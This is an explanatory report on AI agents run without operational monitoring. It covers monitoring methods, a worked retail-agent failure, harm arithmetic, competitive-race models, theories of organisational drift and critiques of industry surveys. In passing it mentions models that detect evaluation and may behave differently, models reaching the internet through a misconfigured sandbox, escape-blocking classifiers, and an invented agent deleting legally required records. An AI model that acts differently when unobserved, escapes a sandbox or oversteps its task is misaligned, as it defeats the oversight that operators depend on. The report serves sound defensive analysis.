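# AI agents deployed without operational monitoring: competitive pressure, failures and incident response

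## What operational monitoring of an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's software. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its answer, an agent edits the file or sends the payment itself, then uses the result to choose its next step. Operational monitoring means collecting and examining records of what an agent does while it runs, so that a person or an automated system can intervene. An organisation can connect an agent to live systems without any such monitoring, and competition between companies is one suspected reason why some do. How much the lack of monitoring matters depends on what the agent can reach, how fast it works and how long it takes someone to stop it.

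### Agents and the places where they run

The term "agent" has no settled definition, but the definitions in use overlap a good deal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, describes systems that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions, and that work without continuous human intervention. Some of these systems can also start other agents to handle parts of a job.

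*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, with four criteria for deciding which products belonged in its catalogue of 30 agents. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It must pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls (requests from the model to a tool, such as a database query) without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things as well as converse, so it needs write access to a computer. It must also handle vague instructions and new tasks. Write access probably matters most for monitoring, because a system that has it could delete a file after misunderstanding an instruction.

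Agents run with access to real systems in three settings. In the most visible, a customer buys or downloads an agent as a product and connects it to a mailbox, a shop's order system or the web. The maker and the customer each see only part of what happens. Staufer and colleagues point out that the maker of a platform for building agents cannot foresee every way it will be used, while the business that deploys the agent cannot inspect the underlying model.

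Companies also run agents on their own internal systems, and AI laboratories do so heavily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service. A year earlier, it would have refused outright to grant that access.

The remaining setting is training and evaluation. In training, a model repeatedly attempts practice tasks and receives a reward for success; in an evaluation, testers measure what it can do. Both normally happen inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. But a sandbox can be misconfigured, so an agent's actions can still affect real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers, among other things, Claude models that reached the real internet through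 a gap in a sandbox's configuration.

### Monitoring and the other safeguards

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as collecting and analysing data from a system in use to observe its health, detect faults and support timely mitigation. Under this definition, a log that reaches nobody in time to act is not monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "operational monitoring" more narrowly, for checks on whether the infrastructure provides a steady service. It puts checks on whether the system still does its job under "functionality". For an agent with write access, both kinds of check belong together, so this report uses "operational monitoring" to cover both.

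Testing before release happens in controlled conditions, without the systems and people the agent will work with. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why good results may not carry over to real use. The same input can produce different behaviour, and real use involves combinations of conditions that no tester tried. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not. An operator can use tests to estimate how often an agent will go wrong, but not to detect a failure as it happens.

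Access limits restrict what an agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the access its task requires, so one that answers customers' questions might be able to read the order database but not change it. Such a limit holds whether or not anyone is watching, but it does not prevent harm the agent can do with the access it has. Access limits can also make monitoring harder. Anthropic ran its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and corporate customers' security software could no longer monitor activity inside it. In response, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

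An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent. It resembles monitoring, since a person looks at an action before it happens, but the person may see little of what led up to the request. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, paid less attention to each permission prompt the more prompts they saw. They approved roughly 93% of prompts in its usage data, though this does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* describes another arrangement, "human-on-the-loop", in which the agent runs while people observe and step in when needed. This is monitoring in the proper sense, but it works only if those people notice problems in time.

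In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to combine minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions and continuous monitoring. It lists these as separate measures, so putting one in place does not provide the others.

### One run, six tool calls

Suppose that a retailer runs an agent every night, with the instruction to refund the delivery charge on late parcels and tidy up the complaints queue. On one (invented) night it makes six tool calls:

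1. The agent fetches 40 open complaints.
2. It looks up the 40 parcels in the courier's system, and takes the date on which the courier closed the file for the date of delivery. Fifteen parcels that came on time now count as late.
3. It refunds £4 to each of the 40 customers.
4. It sends 40 apologies.
5. It closes the 40 complaints.
6. To finish the tidying, it orders the deletion of every complaint more than 90 days old, including some that the legal department needs for a lawsuit.

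A trace is the ordered record of such a run. It contains the inputs, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where available. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds the agent's memory reads and writes, and links from each action to its causes. Those links help here because the refunds look faultless until someone compares them with the courier's dates. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In the retailer's case, a line about clearing out old complaints would give warning of the deletion before the agent ordered it.

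Real-time blocking checks an action before the tool carries it out, and stops it if it breaks a rule or looks dangerous. A rule against bulk deletion would stop the sixth call before anything was lost. Anthropic built such a blocker for its evaluation environments in the summer of 2026. When the automated classifier flags an attempt to break out, the blocker stops the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. But the retailer's blocker would let the refunds through, because each is small, the task calls for refunds, and nothing in the request itself is wrong. An approval gate would probably do no better, since the reviewer would see a proposal to refund 40 customers £4 each and would naturally approve it.

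Offline review examines all traces, or a sample of them, after the actions have happened. A reviewer who reads this trace the next morning can compare the dates with the refunds and correct the agent before its next run, but the £60 in needless refunds has already been paid out. Review also comes too late to prevent the deletion, though it can show what to look for in the backups. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that tools that collect traces are retrospective and do not themselves influence a run in progress.

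Reviewers can also compare many runs, which reveals different faults. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times on synthetic documents. Monitoring within single runs produced many findings, all of low severity. Comparing runs produced far fewer, but 24% were critical. Neither method picked out the errors the researchers had planted in the documents, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked them.

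### Why ordinary software monitoring falls short

The retailer's usual dashboards would show nothing wrong that night. Software operators watch mainly for outages, slowness and errors, and here every system stayed up and every call succeeded. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of HTTP 200, the code a web service returns when a request has gone through. Operators conventionally treat it as a sign of health, but it doesn't show that the agent made the right request. Naveed and colleagues describe the same gap in machine learning generally, where a system may stay available and return technically valid responses while getting worse at its job. An agent can also take unsafe steps and still reach a correct final answer, so checking the answer alone can miss them.

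A failure may also appear many steps after its cause. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System*, an out-of-date item in an agent's memory at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18. Averages are little help because, as Boston and colleagues note, a system with 87% mean accuracy may be reliable on routine work but fail unpredictably on the difficult cases, where most of the risk lies. And if an outsider has manipulated the agent through something it read, the log may contain only what Anthropic describes as a successful, authorised call.

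### Four ways to lack monitoring

People who call an agent "unmonitored" may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes there is no record. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. The researchers worked from public information, so some products may have had features that their makers never documented. A record can also be incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's tools may operate outside the boundary that the operator monitors.

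Perhaps more often, the records exist but nobody examines them. The same agencies observe that agents' logs grow very large and that much of the content is repetitive or loosely structured. Anthropic has admitted that, although it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, after the fact.

An alert can also reach a person who does not understand it. In Anthropic's training work, automated monitors flagged flawed practice environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. A high volume of alerts makes such mistakes more likely. The monitors that Boston and colleagues tested produced more than 10,000 findings, and fixed rules passed 243 of them to human investigators. That number is manageable, but the test was synthetic, so it cannot show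 whether a live company would pick out the right findings.

Finally, someone may understand an alert but have no plan or means for stopping the agent. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on found it "unclear" what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Four of the 30 products in the Index acted autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let the operator stop only all agents at once, which few will want to do over one suspicious run. Naveed and colleagues found that existing approaches have largely automated detection, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. More logging does not help a company with this problem, and it may make matters worse at one whose staff already dismiss correct alerts.

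### The arithmetic of stopping an agent

Time to detection runs from the first harmful or out-of-scope action until someone able to respond notices it. Time to containment runs from that same action until the agent stops, and so includes detection plus however long it takes to understand the alert and act on it. If an agent takes *r* damaging actions per hour, each costing *c* on average, and containment takes *T* hours, then the harm is roughly

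*H = r × c × T*

until there is nothing left to damage.

Suppose an agent with a mistaken filter deletes customer records at 2,000 a second from a table of 30,000, emptying it in 15 seconds. An alarm wakes an engineer after five seconds, but the engineer needs four minutes to log in and stop the agent. All 30,000 records are deleted, as they would have been without the alarm. Saving even half of them would have required stopping the agent within 7.5 seconds, which is too fast for offline review and almost too fast for a person. Blocking the deletions before they ran, or withholding permission to delete, would have prevented the loss. A backup would have limited the damage.

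The retailer's refund error does its damage slowly by comparison. If it costs £60 every night and nobody notices until the quarterly accounts 90 nights later, the loss is £5,400. A weekly review would limit the loss to £420 at most, and a daily review to £60. A blocking system, however expensive, could save only that last £60. Reviewing only a sample of traces gives up some of the benefit. If each night's trace has a one-in-twenty chance of review, the error runs for 20 nights on average and costs £1,200. If the reviewer recognises the error only half the time, the average doubles to 40 nights and £2,400, as it would if the company read half as many traces.

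The formula works only if harm is steady, and often it is not. A password leaked in one second can cause damage for months after the agent has stopped. Blocking does not catch everything either. Anthropic reports that the automated approval mode in Claude Code stops roughly 83% of what it calls overeager behaviours before they execute, which leaves about one in six to any later review. Live checks also add latency, which Anthropic accepts in order to inspect what tools return to the agent. Customers bear that delay on every run, even when nothing goes wrong.

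## Why competitors may skimp on monitoring: models and theories

Monitoring a running agent costs money and slows the agent down, and building the monitoring system can delay a launch. A company with rivals may therefore be tempted to put monitoring off, even if its managers expect an unmonitored agent to cause trouble. Game theorists have worked out when companies should be expected to do so. Sociologists and engineers who study accidents offer other explanations of neglect, in which competition matters less or not at all.

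### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c − s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

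A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s × e* more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The team stops trimming when gain and loss balance, at

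*s = µ / (e × n)*

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Since all the teams reason alike, this is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With *µ* = 1, the formulas for this case and for two better-informed ones give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
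|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More enmity between teams raises the danger, and more teams usually raise it too. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking more risk, and a leader that sees a close follower cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams can, however, reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In one such case (*µ* = 4, *e* = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

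These results depend on strong assumptions: precautions always slow a team down, the winner takes everything, each team chooses once, and no customer, court or regulator intervenes. Those assumptions may suit a race to transformative AI, but they fit the monitoring of an ordinary company's agent poorly. A company can add monitoring after launch, and most of its agent's failures will be small enough to learn from. The result about knowledge also concerns capability, so it doesn't give companies a reason to hide how well they monitor.

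### Two firms and a three-month delay

A smaller, invented example is easier to apply. Firms A and B are about to sell similar agents, and each expects a profit of £10 million if they launch together. Monitoring costs £1 million and delays a launch by three months. A firm that launches three months ahead takes £4 million of profit from the other. An unmonitored agent does £10 million of damage on average, but the firm that sold it pays only 30% of that, or £3 million, while customers and strangers bear the rest. The firms choose at the same time. Their profits in millions of pounds, A's first, are:

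| | B monitors | B skips monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **A monitors** | 9, 9 | 5, 11 |
| **A skips monitoring** | 11, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B monitors, A earns 11 by skipping monitoring and 9 by monitoring. If B skips, A earns 7 by skipping and 5 by monitoring. A therefore earns more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. When both skip, each earns 7 instead of the 9 it would have earned if both had monitored, and everyone else loses £14 million.

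Without a rival, A would have monitored, because spending £1 million would save it £3 million. In general, a firm skips monitoring when

*m + g > L*

where *m* is the cost of monitoring, *g* the gain from launching first and *L* the firm's own share of the damage. Competition makes a difference only when *L* lies between *m* and *m + g*, here between £1 million and £5 million. Below that range a firm neglects monitoring even with the market to itself, and above it the firm monitors even in a race.

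Liability works by raising *L*. If courts made each firm pay 60% of the damage, *L* would be £6 million and both would monitor. Both would also monitor if the early firm took only £1 million from the late one, perhaps because customers could easily switch later. In that case *m + g* would fall to £2 million, less than the £3 million at stake.

A rule requiring both firms to monitor needs an expected penalty above £2 million, which is what a firm gains by skipping. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed £8 million. The firms might well welcome such a rule, because it leaves each of them with £9 million instead of £7 million. An unenforced promise to each other would fail if they competed only once. If they keep launching competing products, and each would respond to a broken promise by never monitoring again, the promise can hold as long as every round has at least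 a 50% chance of being followed by another. But each firm must also be able to tell whether the other is monitoring, and monitoring happens inside a company, where rivals can't see it.

### Cooperation and later models

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. They name five conditions that help competitors cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the table. Both competitors should do well if both monitor (9 each) and badly if both skip monitoring (7 each). A competitor that monitors alone should lose little (5, against 7 if it also skipped), and one that skips alone should gain little (11, against 9 if it also monitored).

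Drug companies also profit from launching early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers penalize them for failures. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, where buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, developers may not know either, and much of the harm falls on outsiders. Their argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but they concede that there may be none, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research and wait for the market and the rules to become clearer.

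More recent models describe a race that unfolds over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. The distinction is useful here because a firm without a rival would still leave most of the damage to other people, but would have no contest to win. The paper also summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Ignorance made the teams safer in Armstrong's model, where they chose only once, but firms that meet repeatedly need information to see whether a rival is holding back.

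These models rest on assumptions that limit how well they apply to monitoring. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a company's new capabilities create profit and risk only after a deployment lag. This assumption fits products better than agents that laboratories run on their own systems, because those agents can do damage before any release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fixes the speed at which players learn about safety, so a player cannot choose to spend more on learning.

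### An experimental race

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people. They paired the players online and asked them to act as competing companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against an opponent who chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe. Against an opponent who chose Unsafe, the figures were 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the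 player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Participants still chose Unsafe often at every level. Contrary to two preregistered predictions, participants were no more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

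The opponent's last move did predict participants' choices. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they say the patterns do not establish causes.

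The game's main limitation for studying competition is that every participant had a rival. The unsafe option had a higher payoff in each round whatever the opponent did, so some people would presumably have chosen it even without a rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier language models, which adopted more extreme policies than people did and are therefore doubtful stand-ins for managers.

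### Neglect that nobody chose

In the race models, somebody weighs safety against speed and chooses speed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for such a choice in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber seal, or O-ring, failed in a booster rocket. She found instead that people had come to accept departures from their own standards through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable. She calls this the normalisation of deviance in her chapter in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

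The shuttle's design allowed no damage to the seals, but damage appeared on the second flight. Engineers analysed it, calculated a safety margin and judged the damage acceptable, which set a precedent for later decisions. Warnings were hard to interpret at the time. A flight with seal damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to recur, while others happened so often that they came to look normal. Senior reviewers relied on the project's own analysis, and the internal safety staff depended on NASA for money and authority and could not run independent tests.

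Schedule pressure mattered, though less simply than in the race model. NASA halted flights for clearly dangerous problems but would not take time to study small, ambiguous ones. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, reports that the archives contradicted the popular story that managers knew the risk and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. On the eve of the launch, people followed the usual rules in a situation those rules did not fit.

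Suppose an agent saves a file outside its assigned folder. A reviewer finds no harm and closes the alert. After ten such alerts, the team filters out the whole category, and the eleventh file overwrites something important. According to Vaughan's theory, this kind of neglect begins after a company has installed monitoring and grows with every harmless run, even without competitors. More logging would do little to prevent it, because NASA's engineers examined the damage flight after flight and still came to accept it. Reviewers who do not report to the team running the agent might help more.

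Vaughan also compares NASA with US air traffic control. Both were monopolies, short of public money and working to tight schedules, but only NASA suffered repeated catastrophes. Air traffic controllers handled standardised aircraft, argued openly with one another and, from the 1990s, had a legal right to help design new technology. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference prevented repeated catastrophes in air traffic control. Still, NASA's record shows that serious neglect can occur without a commercial rival. NASA may still have faced competition of another kind, since, as Vaughan points out, public agencies also compete for money and standing.

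In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gives cost pressure a larger role. He describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of acceptable performance. Managers push away from economic failure and workers from unacceptable workload, so both push towards the third boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and tend to keep those that save money or effort.

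Backup defences hide this drift because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. No department can see how much protection the other departments have already given up. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, different people had made decisions about the ship's design, loading, passenger numbers and timetable, each trying to do their own job cheaply.

Monitoring is often one of several defences around an agent, alongside a sandbox, access limits and approval gates. If a company cuts its reviews from every trace to one in twenty, nothing visible happens as long as the other defences work. Meanwhile, another team may widen the agent's access because it expects the monitors to catch any mistakes. Drift theory thus predicts that defences will weaken slowly across several teams, without any single decision causing it. Competition can speed this up, but so can budget cuts or overworked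 staff.

Rasmussen based his theory largely on accidents, so his evidence leaves out organisations that drifted without coming to harm. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the theory into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. This is good evidence that the theory is coherent, but not that companies behave as it describes.

### The case against blaming competition

In the two-firm example, whether a firm monitors depends almost entirely on how much of the damage it pays for. A firm that bore all £10 million would monitor whether or not it was racing. A company that runs an agent on its own systems bears most of the loss if the agent deletes a database. If such companies still neglect monitoring, racing is a poor explanation unless the prize for speed is very large.

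Competition may even encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The firms bear the cost of accidents and can reduce it by paying for safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each firm generally invests more in safety than it would if the firms coordinated to maximise their joint profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, when two firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in one firm's costs is worth a third more to that firm than to the industry as a whole.

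This objection to the race model is valid but limited. Joint profit is a low benchmark because it ignores the harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors can still lower what each firm spends, since it shrinks their profits. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and safety never delays a launch in the model, although that delay is what drives a race. The model also covers investment in training data rather than monitoring.

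Monitoring may also speed up deployment. A company that finds faults within a day, before they add up as the retailer's refund error did, can release an agent earlier and correct it in use. Rasmussen suggests, without measuring the effect, that people who can see the boundary of safe operation may work more effectively because they can stay close to it instead of keeping a wide margin. If monitoring saved each firm in the example £3 million in repairs and lost customers, its net cost in a race would fall from £5 million to £2 million, and both would monitor. A firm short of cash may still skip monitoring, because it delays the launch and the savings come only afterwards.

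A company can neglect monitoring even if it has no competitors. Suppose it would pay for 30% of the damage caused by an unmonitored agent, and could prevent that damage by spending £1 million on monitoring. If the agent would do £10 million of damage but managers expect only £3 million, they expect the company to pay £0.9 million and will not buy the monitoring. Askell and colleagues list such overconfidence as a reason for underinvestment separate from competition. Managers who estimate the damage correctly may still reject monitoring if it costs £4 million, because the company would lose only £3 million without it.

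Sometimes nobody works out whether monitoring is worthwhile, because the product team assumes that the security team is watching the agent and the security team assumes that the supplier is. Divided responsibility can also lead to neglect when everyone calculates correctly. In Tsoy's model, the provider has no competitor but may still underinvest, because its fees do not compensate it for all the benefits its customers receive.

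### Observations that would separate the explanations

Managers' own reports of pressure cannot settle the matter, because people may blame deadlines in any of these situations. Records of what a company did and when would be more useful.

| Observation | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| A company cuts its monitoring plan soon after a rival announces a launch | Racing |
| Companies offer to monitor on condition that their rivals do the same | Racing |
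| Neglect is as common among monopolies and public bodies as in crowded markets | Any explanation except commercial racing |
| Reviewers saw early alerts and wrote down why they were acceptable, and the accepted kinds multiplied after harmless runs | Normalisation of deviance |
| Several teams loosened reviews and access limits little by little, with no overall decision on record | Drift |
| A company starts monitoring after learning of another's accident, though neither the law nor its market has changed | Ignorance |
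| A company adopts monitoring when the price falls, though installation takes as long as before | Cost |
| Each team, asked who watches the agent, names another | Unclear ownership |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. A price war speeds up drift, so a slow decline in a crowded market fits both Rasmussen's model and the race model. An accident elsewhere may change what customers demand as well as what managers know. A better test than cheap, quick monitoring would be monitoring that is expensive but quick to install. A company that skips monitoring only because it is racing should accept the expense, while one that skips it because of the cost should still refuse.

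## What surveys say about unmonitored agents

Companies rarely publish the records that would show why they do or don't monitor their agents. Surveys are far more common. They ask managers and security staff to estimate how well their own companies monitor agents, and most respondents admit to gaps. But the sponsors usually sell monitoring or security products, and the percentages often measure something narrower or vaguer than the headlines suggest. Several of the best-known 2026 surveys are also older than they look, because they use responses collected in December 2025 or January 2026.

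### Is it 47% or 53%?

The most widely quoted figure comes from Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing AI agents. It said that 47% of the agents at large American and British firms were "not actively monitored and not secured". The polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people for Gravitee, which describes them as chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) reports on the same survey but gives the unmonitored share as 53%.

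The two figures, 47% and 53%, add up to 100%, so somebody has probably mistaken the share of agents that companies monitor for the share they don't. The lower figure fits the other results better. In Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), the unmonitored share ranges from 42% in healthcare to 50% in manufacturing, with financial services at 47%. An overall average of 53% would require much higher figures in the industries that Gravitee left out.

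Gravitee also estimates that 1.5 million agents are at risk of "going rogue". According to CSO Online, Gravitee multiplied the average of 36.9 agents per company by the roughly 85,000 American and British businesses with at least 250 employees. That gives 3.1 million agents, of which 47% is about 1.5 million (53% would be nearly 1.7 million).

This calculation assumes that the respondents' companies are typical of all businesses of that size. It also seems to treat an average across companies as an average across agents. Suppose one company has 10 agents and monitors none, while another has 90 and monitors them all. The average company leaves 50% of its agents unmonitored, but only 10% of all the agents are unmonitored. The estimate of 1.5 million is too high if companies with more agents monitor a larger share of them, and too low if they monitor a smaller share.

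The wording is also unclear. An agent that is "not monitored and not secured" lacks both protections, but CSO Online's phrase, "not actively monitored and secured", could include an agent that lacks only one. By March, Gravitee was calling the same agents simply "unmonitored". A respondent whose company logs everything an agent does but never reads the logs could reasonably have counted that agent as either monitored or unmonitored.

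### Visibility, maturity and ownership

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports survey results from 804 senior managers in nine countries, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million and agents already running. Rubrik, which sells data recovery and agent monitoring, supported the research. Of the managers, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents run unmonitored, since a company could monitor an agent that its security team had never assessed.

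Two-thirds of these organisations lacked full visibility into their agents. That group could include companies that had lost track of only one agent in fifty, so the figure does not support a Rubrik executive's claim that two-thirds "cannot tell you what their agents did five minutes ago". The answers about recovery are more useful. Only 30% had robust, fully tested means of undoing what an agent had done, and 43% said that their recovery processes did not cover all agents or all types of incident.

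Other surveys give different figures for visibility. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* summarises a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, in which 23% claimed full visibility, a figure Rubrik itself thought too high. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* reports that 47% of 306 security executives were confident they could identify every agent in their environment. Okta sells software that controls who or what can log in to a company's systems.

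In a larger survey by Deloitte, a consultancy, 21% of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries said that their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents. The question covered more than monitoring. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails of an agent's actions. The other 79% therefore probably include leaders whose companies monitor agents well but have never written down which decisions need approval. They may also include leaders whose companies have hardly any agents, because Deloitte chose respondents for their involvement in AI programmes generally.

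The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, announced in April that 82% of enterprises surveyed had unknown AI agents in their environments. Token Security, an American company, commissioned the survey of 418 IT and security professionals, according to the trade news site The Paypers. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so unneeded agents may keep their passwords and permissions.

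Zenity, which sells agent security, commissioned a separate survey for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). In it, 58% of organisations said detection and response took five hours or longer. Five hours would be quick enough for the retailer's refund error, but far too slow for an agent deleting customer records.

In the same survey, only 15% of organisations said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer was between 26% and 50% of agents. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports a similar problem from a survey of 2,050 engineers and IT operations staff by Splunk, which makes monitoring software. In that survey, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing it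 was that a different team was in charge.

Few of these surveys distinguish between checking that an agent is running and checking that it is doing the right thing, but VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* does. In June 2026 the technology news site asked people at 157 organisations what their live monitoring was built to watch. About half (51%) tracked only measures of whether the agent was functioning, such as speed, cost and errors, while 23% automatically checked whether its output was correct. The retailer with the faulty refunds would belong to the 51%, and would probably have told Gravitee that it monitored its agent.

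### The fall from 75% to 56%

VentureBeat also asks whether organisations would let an agent put a code or system change into production based on automated tests alone. This question is about approval gates rather than monitoring, but it is one of the few that have been asked repeatedly. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some such changes or were building towards them within a year, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

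Samples of this size can show a trend only if the change is large enough. August had 140 respondents, 16% of whom had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of about 118 people. July had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). If a similar proportion had no agents, the 75% is a share of about 91. For two random samples of those sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the fall from 75% to 56% runs from roughly 6 to 32 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 tries. A fall of less than about 13 points could not have been distinguished from chance.

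The samples were not random, though. Each month a different group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part, and the formula doesn't account for that. Plumb examines one possible distortion, which is that the share of respondents with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because purchasers were keener than everyone else on automated approval in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among purchasers alone, the figure dropped from 88% to 61%.

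Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom change their software that quickly, so it seems more likely that a rather different group of companies answered in August. If so, this may partly explain the change in attitudes to human approval.

In June, 34% of organisations already allowed unreviewed changes by low-risk agents and 33% were working towards it, apparently as shares of all respondents. The equivalent August figures were 27% and 20%. The drop in organisations already allowing such changes is small enough to be due to chance. The drop in those working towards it was larger, but plans are easier to revise than existing practice. The surveys are therefore moderate evidence that enthusiasm cooled over the summer, but weak evidence that companies put people back in charge of their agents. Surveying the same companies each month would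 give much better evidence.

### What the makers of agents publish

The AI Agent Index avoids some of these problems because it did not rely on guesses. Staufer and colleagues searched documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers for 45 pieces of information about each of the Index's 30 products. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The products' makers then had four weeks to send corrections, though only four makers sent substantive comments.

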